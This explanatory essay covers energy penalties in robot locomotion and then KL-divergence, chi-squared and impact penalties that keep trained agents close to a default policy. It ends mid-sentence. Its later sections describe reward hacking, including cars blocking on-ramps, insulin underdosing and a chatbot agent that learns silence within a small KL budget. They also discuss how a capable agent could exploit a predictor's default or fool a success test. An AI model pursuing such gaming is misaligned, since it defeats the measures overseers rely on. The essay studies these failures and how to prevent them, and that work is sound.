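The designer of a walking robot has to decide what counts as energy use. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to hold a target speed and penalized it for the mechanical work of its motors. They did not program any pattern of steps. The robot learned to walk at low speed, trot at medium speed and bounce at high speed.

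### The reward and the survival bonus

The robot, a Unitree A1, weighs about 12 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. A hundred times a second, a neural network takes in the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and which feet touch the ground, and sets a target angle for every joint. Fu and colleagues trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

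$$r=\big(-20\,|v_x-v^*|-v_y^2-\omega^2\big)-0.04\sum_{j=1}^{12}\tau_j\,\dot q_j+20\,v^*.$$

The terms in brackets penalize the robot for missing its target forward speed $v^*$, for drifting sideways at speed $v_y$ and for turning at rate $\omega$. The sum estimates energy use by multiplying each motor's torque $\tau_j$ (its turning force) by the speed of its joint $\dot q_j$, which gives mechanical power in watts. The last term is a survival bonus that the robot receives at every step until the episode ends. An episode lasts ten seconds, or less if the body drops too low or tilts too far.

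At a target of 0.9 metres per second, the bonus is 18 per step. The trained robot loses about 1.4 for going slightly too fast and 1.6 for energy (if the paper's energy figures, which have no unit, are in joules), so it scores about 15. A robot that stands still loses 18 for missing the target, so it scores zero. The bonus counters an incentive to fail early, because without it the trained robot would score −3 per step and the motionless one −18, while a robot that fell over at once would lose almost nothing.

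### The gaits that appeared

Fu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three speeds. They compared these networks in simulation with a conventional controller that follows a hand-coded step pattern and does not directly minimize energy. Speeds are in metres per second.

| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional | Speed of the real robot |
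|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 |
| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, all feet landing almost together | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 |

The learned walk used about a third as much energy as the conventional one, but the advantage almost vanished at high speed. These savings are estimates for a simulated robot, because Fu and colleagues report no energy measurements from the physical one. The networks worked on the physical robot without further training, and its feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. The speeds in the last column are averages of three trials.

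Using another version trained on rougher ground and under more varied conditions, the real robot roughly followed the walking pattern on rocks, but stones kept interrupting its steps. On loose planks, its footfalls had no regular pattern.

When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every network learned to tap the robot's feet rapidly, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. They warn that such tapping can burn out motors, but they did not measure any damage. The energy term was not enough to produce good gaits, since all ten runs that used it on perfectly flat training ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits.

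The match between speed and gait is also less general than the paper's title suggests. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) penalized energy on a newer robot, the Unitree Go2, and it trotted at every speed. They suggest this may be because their penalty was not divided by the distance travelled, but Fu and colleagues didn't divide theirs either. When Fu and colleagues trained one network on random target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and they recovered the bounce by having the network first copy the three specialists. Training one network for all speeds may therefore be the more important cause.

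### What torque times speed leaves out

Designers need a formula for energy because these robots learn in simulators, which have no battery to meter. Fu and colleagues gave a different reason for estimating energy, which was that they regarded the robot's actual consumption as impossible to measure directly. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about a small humanoid. But *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports electrical power recorded on a Go2 throughout its walks.

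Torque times speed is zero whenever a joint is still, so it omits the power a motor uses to hold the joint in place. Suppose a motor holds a bent leg with a torque of 10 N·m. If it produces 1 N·m per ampere and its windings have a resistance of 0.2 ohms, it draws 10 amperes and turns $10^2\times0.2=20$ watts into heat.

When a motor brakes, its torque opposes the motion, so the product of torque and velocity is negative and the penalty becomes a reward. The paper mentions no correction for this, so it is unclear whether the trained robots benefited from it. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, uses the absolute value of the work instead, so braking earns no reward.

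An energy penalty should subtract braking energy only if the robot's electronics can recover it. Ségas and colleagues fitted their formula to the power they had recorded, and it treats braking energy as returning to the Go2's power supply. The robot in *Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Lunar Gravity* (2025) can't recover that energy, so its energy penalty includes both the energy lost in braking and the heat in the motor windings.

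### What each penalty favours

The table applies five measures to the motor in the example. All columns except squared torque are in watts. The two battery-power columns add heat to mechanical power, as *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots* (2025) does for a battery that braking can't recharge.

| What the joint does | Squared torque | Torque × speed | Absolute value | Battery power, braking energy lost | Battery power, braking energy recovered |
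|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 10 N·m without moving | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pushes with 10 N·m at 3 rad/s | 100 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Brakes with 10 N·m at 3 rad/s | 100 | −30 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Pushes with 2 N·m at 15 rad/s | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30.8 | 30.8 |

A penalty on squared torque favours light, fast movements and straight legs, which need less torque to support the body. It is 25 times as large for the slow push as for the fast one, although both do the same mechanical work. (Under some assumptions, a penalty on squared control effort is also a KL divergence from the behaviour of the uncontrolled system.) A penalty on absolute mechanical power is the same for both pushes and is zero while the robot holds a deep crouch. Of these measures, only battery power accounts for both movement and holding in the right proportion.

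Many designers also penalize jerky action, usually through the squared change in the joint targets from one step to the next. This penalty favours smooth movement, but it is zero when a robot holds still, even in a posture that takes a lot of energy to maintain. Fu and colleagues found that torque, changes in torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell as their robot learned to save energy, although the reward did not penalize any of them separately.

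Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) penalized a small robot for energy lost to electrical heat and friction in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the weight on this penalty and tested each resulting controller in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second.

| Penalty | Average power (watts) | Speed error (m/s) | Body height (metres) |
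|---|---|---|---|
| Power, weight 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 | 0.23 |
| Power, weight 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 | 0.24 |
| Power, weight 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 | 0.24 |
| Power, weight 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Power, weight 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| Power, weight 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.23 |
| Torque, joint speed and acceleration | 15.5 | 0.122 | 0.27 |

With separate penalties on torque, joint speed and acceleration, the robot had about the same speed error as with a power weight of 2 but used 29 percent more power. The comparison somewhat favours the power penalty, because that penalty was designed to reduce power. Still, a single weight in physical units is easier to set than three weights in different units.

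A robot uses power even when it does no mechanical work, and including this power can change which gait uses the least energy per metre. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula with a constant term of 42 watts to the battery use of a Unitree Go1. If the A1 in Fu and colleagues' experiment also drew a constant 42 watts, its energy per metre would rise from 31 to about 150 joules for the slow walk, from 41 to about 85 for the trot, and from 91 to about 120 for the third gait. The slow walk would then use the most energy per metre instead of the least, and a robot free to choose its speed would use less energy per metre by trotting. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) measures such constant loads with battery tests, including one in which the robot hangs from a crane with its motors switched on but idle.

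### A gait that saves energy and overheats one motor

Total energy can be the wrong cost to minimize even when it is measured accurately, because one motor can overheat while the total stays low. A Go2 shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 °C. According to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor eventually raises its temperature by roughly 20 °C. Suppose one gait produces 10 watts of heat in each of the twelve motors, and another produces 5 watts in eleven of them and 50 in the last. The second gait wastes less power, 105 watts instead of 120. But in a room at 26 °C, if no heat passed between motors, every motor in the first gait would settle at about 46 °C, while the hottest motor in the second would heat toward about 126 °C and trigger a shutdown.

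Ségas and colleagues found this problem on a real robot. Their baseline policy was trained with penalties on joint power and on uneven power use across joints. Carrying a 5-kilogram load at 1 metre per second, the robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. They replaced both penalties with one that concentrates on the hottest motors. In a room 4 °C warmer, the robot with the new policy walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres until the battery ran down. Its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature.

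Ségas and colleagues trained on a prediction of where each motor's temperature would eventually settle, based on the last second of torques and joint speeds, because the temperature itself hardly changes in an episode of a few seconds. Walking faster cools the motors, so the prediction uses the commanded walking speed to keep the robot from lowering its penalty by exceeding it. They also rejected a penalty on temperature differences between motors, because the robot could reduce it by heating the cool ones.

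### Why a heavy penalty makes a robot stand still

In the reward that Fu and colleagues used, suppose that the robot moves straight ahead at a speed $v$ no higher than the target and uses $E$ joules per metre. If $w$ is the weight on energy, its score per step is

$$20v^*-20(v^*-v)-wEv=v\,(20-wE).$$

Moving is worthwhile only if $E$ is less than $20/w$. With the energy weight $w$ set to 0.04, the limit is 500 joules per metre, far above what the trained robots used. The weight would have to be about twelve times higher before standing still scored better than trotting. But a robot thrashing about early in training may well use more than 500 joules per metre, and it then does best to stop moving. This may be why the robot first learned to stand still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, and only later to walk.

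Other rewards make standing still more attractive at low speeds. Kordos and colleagues use a tracking reward that peaks at the commanded speed $v^*$ and falls to $e^{-v^{*2}/0.25}$ of its maximum for a motionless robot. That robot receives 2 percent of the maximum at a command of 1 metre per second, but 85 percent at 0.2 metres per second. An energy penalty weight that works at a fast walk can therefore make the robot stand still when it is commanded to walk slowly. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that a fixed weight usually works only in a narrow range of speeds, and divides the energy penalty by speed instead.

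Even without standing still, a robot can save energy by moving too little. In the Solo12 table, the policy with the lowest power follows its speed command badly, and Aractingi and colleagues regard training at weights above 10 as a failure. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) compares energy only between runs that climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. In episodes with one step climbed, raising the weight from 0 to 8 cut average energy from 740 to 505 joules but also reduced reliability.

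A common remedy is to introduce the penalty late. Aractingi and colleagues multiply all their penalties by a factor that rises from zero to one during training, so the robot first learns to follow commands in any way it can. Ségas and colleagues switch on the heat penalty after 5,000 training iterations, when the robot can already cross the terrain. This helps a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk, but it doesn't help if standing still remains the best policy once the penalty reaches its full weight.

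### Putting speed or safety first

A floor on performance addresses that case. If a designer of the Solo12 allowed a speed error of at most 0.15 metres per second, the best policy in the table would be the one with a weight of 4, which uses 10.2 watts.

Mahankali and colleagues set the minimum task performance as high as possible, so energy only decides among the policies that perform the task best. They train a second network on the task alone and raise the weight on the task whenever the main network does worse. On flat ground in simulation, the method tracked speed better than ordinary training with any of nine energy weights, though at low speeds it used more energy than ordinary training with the best-tuned weight. On rough ground, it used less energy than that baseline and did better at commanded speeds of 0.4 metres per second and above.

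Huang and colleagues instead set a limit on energy and maximized performance within it. They had first tried penalties with weights across three orders of magnitude, but low weights saved no energy and high ones made the robot fall often. With a limit, training automatically adjusts the penalty weight to keep the robot's energy use within it. At 0.1 metres per second, the robot stayed within 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, without falling more. They still had to search for a good limit, which took about four hours each time, but a limit in watts is easier to interpret than an abstract weight. An energy limit does not guarantee performance, and one set too low would again leave the robot standing still.

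Kordos and colleagues give hardware limits priority. When a joint exceeds a limit on torque, speed or acceleration, the robot loses up to 25 percent of its current and later rewards, as if the episode had ended there with that probability. The robot exceeded its most frequently broken limit on 0.5 percent of steps. When they replaced the limits with ordinary penalties, this rate was 1.9 percent, and only one of the three penalty weights they tried produced a stable trot. With no limits at all, the rate was 53 percent. The robot trained without limits also used more energy than one trained without an energy penalty, because it had learned movements that exploited errors in the simulator.

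### Effects on obstacles, impacts and falls

A robot can save energy by lifting its feet less, but this makes it more likely to trip. Kordos and colleagues found that a robot with an energy penalty and a map of the ground ahead lifted its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground, so it saved effort mainly where low steps were safe. Without the map, the robot kept one front leg stretched out to feel for obstacles and made little progress on difficult terrain. But robots without a map did equally badly when they had no energy penalty, so the penalty did not cause the poor performance.

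The energy penalty reduced the difficulty of terrain the robot could cross in simulation from level 3.7 to 3.1 on a ten-level scale. It also cut the energy used per unit of weight and distance by 76 percent. Stronger penalties saved more energy and lowered the terrain level further.

On the physical robot, the policy trained with the energy penalty completed a course with two platforms and a downhill ramp in four of five attempts, while the policy trained without it failed all five. The policy without the penalty had learned a bounding gait, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. In simulation, its stronger impacts with the ground were about 35 percent more forceful than those of the energy-saving trot. Five attempts are few, but another test supports Kordos and colleagues' explanation that bounding leaves less room for timing errors. When they delayed the controls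 by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the speed error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second for the trotting robot and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the bounding robot.

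## Staying close to a trusted policy

A cost can measure changes in behaviour as well as the use of resources such as time, tokens and energy. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalize how far the training moves a model from its earlier behaviour. They measure this as the KL divergence from a default policy, usually a copy of the model from before this training.

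Developers keep a model close to a trusted policy because the reward is imperfect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly. Without a limit on how far it can move from the trusted policy, the language model can learn to write nonsense that scores well.

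### The penalty and the policy it favours

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the default policy, $r(x)$ is the reward for reply $x$, and $\beta$ is the price of one nat. Without the second term, the best policy always gives the single reply with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward measured people's preferences perfectly. With the second term, the best policy is a tilted version of the default:

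$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy $\pi^*$ is best because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The courier in the delivery example followed a tilted policy when the floor was 0.97. Each extra percentage point of success doubled an option's share relative to the others. Asking the colleague was three points more reliable than taking the first route found, so the ratio between their shares rose eightfold, from 0.4 to 3.2.

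If every reply either succeeds or fails, tilting multiplies the probability of every successful reply by the same factor. With a floor of 1, the closest policy is the default with its failures removed. Its divergence from the default is $\ln(1/P_0)$ nats, where $P_0$ is the default's success rate. This is 0.69 nats if the default succeeds half the time and 4.6 if it succeeds once in 100 tries. A developer can get the same policy by discarding failed replies and resampling until one succeeds. Successful replies keep their relative probabilities, including any that succeed in a way nobody wants.

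### Effort as a form of deviation

In robotics, the same divergence can measure effort. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes an agent that directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Its cost includes the divergence of those probabilities from the passive dynamics, which is how the system would behave without control. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can bias a fair coin, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The agent does best by lowering the chance of heads to 27 percent. Its total cost is then 0.38, compared with 0.50 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for forcing tails every time.

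For a physical system, suppose that random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ moves a drone by an amount $x$ at each step, and that a push $u$ shifts the average of $x$ from 0 to $u$. The divergence is the average log-ratio of the two bell curves:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^2-(x-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=\frac{2u^2-u^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is the squared-effort penalty that engineers have long used, with a weight that depends on the noise. It is smaller when the same total effort is spread over more pushes. With $\sigma$ at 1, a single push of 10 incurs a penalty of 50 nats, while ten pushes of 1 incur 5 nats in total.

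Todorov's formulation requires the noise and the control to act on the system in the same way, and the cost of control to fall as the noise grows. A push of 2 has a control cost of 2 nats if $\sigma$ is 1 but only 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 4, because a strong wind often moves the drone that far anyway. The push uses the same battery energy in both cases. One quantity can therefore measure both effort and deviation while conditions stay the same, but a designer who wants to save battery energy in changing weather should measure that energy directly.

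### Comparing actions or comparing situations

A designer must also decide whether to compare the agent's actions with the default's or to compare the situations the two reach. Suppose that on the first of 1,000 steps the agent takes an action that the default takes 1 percent of the time, and then behaves exactly as the default does. That first action adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the total cost, which averages 0.0046 nats per step.

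That one action may lead to a part of the building that the agent never leaves and that the default enters only this way. The agent then spends all its time where the default spends 1 percent. Comparing the time spent in each state gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, about 1,000 times the average for actions. If the new place yields an extra reward of 0.02 per step and the penalty is 1 per nat, the extra reward easily exceeds a penalty on actions but not a penalty on states.

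Many small changes can add up in the same way. An agent that pushes a randomly drifting quantity by a tenth of $\sigma$ at every step incurs a penalty of 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the quantity has moved by $100\sigma$ on average, while its random drift has a standard deviation of only about $32\sigma$. The average result is therefore more than three standard deviations from the default's, even though each action looked ordinary.

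In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report a case like this from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent doses insulin, and its reward gives too much weight to the insulin's price. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the default, so its actions stayed close to the default's, but the patients' glucose levels were typically far outside the healthy range.

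### A guarantee from comparing visits

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable but imperfect reward as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the default policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the imperfect reward does worse on the true reward than the default policy does. In their traffic simulator, the true reward falls as total commuting time rises, and the imperfect reward is average speed. The two rewards agree under normal driving. But autonomous cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

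Their theorem limits how badly this can go. It compares how often two policies visit each pair of a state and an action, using the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. If $\mu$ is the share of the agent's visits that go to a pair, with later visits discounted, and $\mu_0$ is the default's share, then

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right].$$

For any policy that visits only pairs that the default sometimes visits,

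$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain on the imperfect reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are improvements over the default, measured in each reward's standard deviations under the default. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation on the imperfect reward. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have done worse than the default. Because $r$ depends on the true reward, the designer can't calculate it exactly and has to estimate it from cases that people have judged. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on actions can give a general guarantee of this kind.

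The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes behaviour that is rare under the default policy much more than KL divergence does. If the agent spends 1 percent of its time in a state where the default spends 0.01 percent, and otherwise matches it, the KL divergence is 0.036 nats, while $\chi^2$ is almost 1.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The pandemic simulator controls lockdown rules, and its imperfect reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the tomato world, a robot earns extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model provides the true reward and a smaller one the imperfect reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

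| Environment | Default | No penalty | Actions, KL | Visits, KL | Visits, $\chi^2$ | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

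Every kind of penalty prevented most of the damage. For glucose, the penalty on actions did not improve on the default, but the $\chi^2$ penalty on visits achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only 11 percent, so staying close to the default there prevented most of the possible improvement.

The chatbot results are the least decisive. A chatbot that writes one reply and stops never reaches a new situation, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits. The distinction matters more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The difference between 16.8 and 16.9 is also within the variation between runs.

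These figures are for the best penalty weight of each kind, and finding that weight requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of weights, which makes this less of a concern. However, the divergence between visits has to be estimated, while a program can calculate the divergence between actions directly from the two policies' probabilities. To get the estimate, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and used its output. An agent that trains against this estimate may learn to exploit its errors.

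### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on visits can fail even with the best possible weight. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four small gridworlds: a default policy trained in a version of the world where gaming was impossible, a gaming policy trained on the recorded reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight $\lambda$ would rank the good policy first.

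Let $J$ be a policy's recorded reward and $D$ the divergence of its visits from the default's. The good policy scores higher than the default if

$$\lambda<\frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{default}}}{D_{\text{good}}}.$$

If the gaming policy is further from the default than the good one, the good policy scores higher than the gaming policy if

$$\lambda>\frac{J_{\text{gaming}}-J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{gaming}}-D_{\text{good}}}.$$

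Suppose the recorded rewards are 10 for the default, 14 for the good policy and 30 for the gaming policy, and the divergences from the default are 2 for the good policy and 3 for the gaming policy. The weight would have to be below 2 for the agent to prefer the good policy to the default, and above 16 for it to prefer the good policy to the gaming one. Any weight large enough to stop the gaming also makes the agent stay with the default. If the gaming policy has the higher recorded reward and is no further from the default than the good policy, no weight works.

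Opryshko and colleagues tested both KL and the square root of $\chi^2$ with each of two ways of adding randomness to the policies, using ten training runs per gridworld. A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases. There was none in any case from the gridworld where diamonds earn 1 point, rocks lose 1, and a switch changes the recorded reward for rocks to 10.

This test ranks three fixed policies and does not train an agent with the penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three and is almost as good as the good policy. That may be why Laidlaw and colleagues did well in their tomato world, while few cases in the similar world tested here had a suitable weight. Opryshko and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. This method needs no default policy, but it does need some early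 experience free of gaming.

### Defaults that a model learned by prediction

So far the default has been a policy that people trust, but a language model's default is usually a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a prediction can't restrain a capable agent. They wrote that all cutting-edge language models at the time were trained to stay close to one.

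KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison, which is part of the problem. Training a predictor makes the divergence of people from the predictor small, but safety requires the divergence of the agent from people to be small. Suppose people never delete a certain log file, and the predictor gives deletion a chance of one in 1,000. The divergence of people from the predictor is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has a divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite divergence from people.

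A careful predictor has to leave some probability for behaviour it has never seen, particularly in new situations. Their main theorem shows how an agent can use that probability. The theorem's idealized predictor considers every computable explanation of its data and gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write it. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts actions that earn almost the maximum reward. If the change takes $k$ extra bits, the second explanation starts with at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't lower this ratio, because the two explanations make identical predictions until then.

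When the event happens, the agent can follow the second explanation. Its total divergence from the trusted policy is then at most about $k\ln 2$ nats, however long it acts. If $k$ is 20, that is about 14 nats, or 0.00014 nats per step over 100,000 steps. The change is short to describe because "get as much reward as possible" is a simple rule, even if carrying it out takes great skill. More training data helps only by making the simplest events that have not yet occurred more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

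No real system is such a predictor, and the theorem gives reason to worry only if near-maximum reward is harmful and the agent is capable enough to get it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher, and the unmodified model played a student. The agent received more reward when a sentiment program rated the student's reply as more positive. They built the agent so that its total divergence in a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats, rather than penalizing it for each nat.

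With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the default policy came at the start, because once a transcript contains several silences, the default also assigns a higher probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the default does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent in nearly that large a share of real conversations, so the agent probably diverged more from people than from the model. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the default's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same,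 the agent was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect a predictor towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, while keeping the KL divergence from that predictor small. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple. The behaviour was no worse than rude, and the experiment used only one model and a reward that nobody would want an agent to maximize. One of the four 10-nat runs was discarded because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of strong optimization, but it makes the effect look more dependable than it was.

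### A default that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious default. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give one action probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and give another action 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The cautious default takes the first action with probability 0.7, never takes the second, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

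If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the default never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so an agent within 10 nats of the default is also within 10 nats of people. This guarantee holds with high probability if the designer sets a low enough bar for what counts as plausible.

Nobody knows how to compute such a default, even approximately, for a large model, so it remains untested. It also needs people who can answer its requests. The chance of a request falls over time in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. For example, the chance could be $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, which would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. The divergence does not include the time people spend answering. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass it.

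### What the default has to be like

Closeness keeps an agent safe only if the default almost never does the harmful thing, including in situations the default rarely reaches. If the default never does it, an agent with a finite divergence from the default never does it either. A small but nonzero probability gives much less protection. Suppose the default causes an accident in one run per million. A policy within 1 nat of the default over a whole run can cause the accident in about 9.5 percent of runs, and one within 0.1 nats can cause it in about 1.2 percent. A $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 1 limits accidents to about 0.1 percent of runs. These are the worst cases, in which the agent gains from the accident and uses all its permitted deviation to cause it.

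An agent that minimizes divergence from a default policy, subject to a success floor, departs from the default only as much as the floor requires, so it is safest when the default already succeeds often and by good means. The same default and floor can therefore be safe for easy tasks and dangerous for hard ones. Suppose the default solves an easy problem honestly 30 percent of the time and fools the success test once in 10,000 tries. With a floor of 0.9, the closest policy that meets the floor fools the test in only 0.03 percent of its attempts. If the default solves a harder problem honestly only once in a million tries and fools the test as often as before, the closest policy fools it 89 percent of the time.

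If the default is itself harmful, the penalty discourages the agent from removing the harm, as with the courier who copied past couriers' use of other people's time. An agent that drops a habit the default follows 90 percent of the time gets a penalty of 2.3 nats, and the penalty is infinite if the default always follows the habit. The definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues use has a similar limit, because an agent that is exactly as harmful as the default does not count as hacking its reward. Korbak and colleagues note that language models tend to pick up offensive and dishonest text from their training data, so a penalty for departing from the original model is partly a penalty for removing those faults.

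A default policy that rarely succeeds gives little protection. If it acts at random and succeeds once in a million tries, an agent that must always succeed needs a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from it, which is also enough to make any one-in-a-million accident certain. A designer who trusts no existing policy might choose inaction as the default, but the KL divergence from a policy that never acts is infinite if the agent ever acts, so deviation from inaction needs a different measure.

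## Deviation from doing nothing, and the problem of a second agent

An impact penalty is a penalty for changing the world relative to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The penalty compares outcomes instead of action probabilities, so it can stay finite when the agent acts. The designer has to decide which changes count and what "doing nothing" means.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

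Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the objective

$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at an ordinary task such as making paperclips, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ is a weight. They put an upper limit on $u$ that the AI can approach without much difficulty, and no limit on $R$. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mu$ is 100. An AI with no impact scores at least 0, so the AI never accepts an $R$ above 0.01, however much better it could then do the task.

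The baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI then estimates how the future would look if the signal got through (event $X$) and if it did not ($\neg X$).

Every action moves some atoms, so the measure has to ignore most changes. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by up to billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is the list of their values, one possible measure of impact is

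$$R=\max_{v}\big|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid \neg X)\big|.$$

Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI uses its own estimates. As a result, effects that the AI could not have predicted don't count against it. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits. The AI could not have foreseen this, so making the breakfast counts as low impact.

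The formula understates the AI's impact when the future is very uncertain. Suppose a million lists of values are equally likely without the AI, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it. Each list has a probability of one in a million in one case and zero in the other, so $R$ is only 0.000001, although the AI has changed every possible future. Adding the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and mention that softer versions could work.

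The choice of quantities matters too. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI that slightly alters the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing every human counts as a much smaller impact than this. A useful measure therefore needs some information about what people care about.

### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

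Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had a different goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Since the equipment serves many purposes, breaking it makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one they should have specified.

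The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. If $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the actual task, the agent receives

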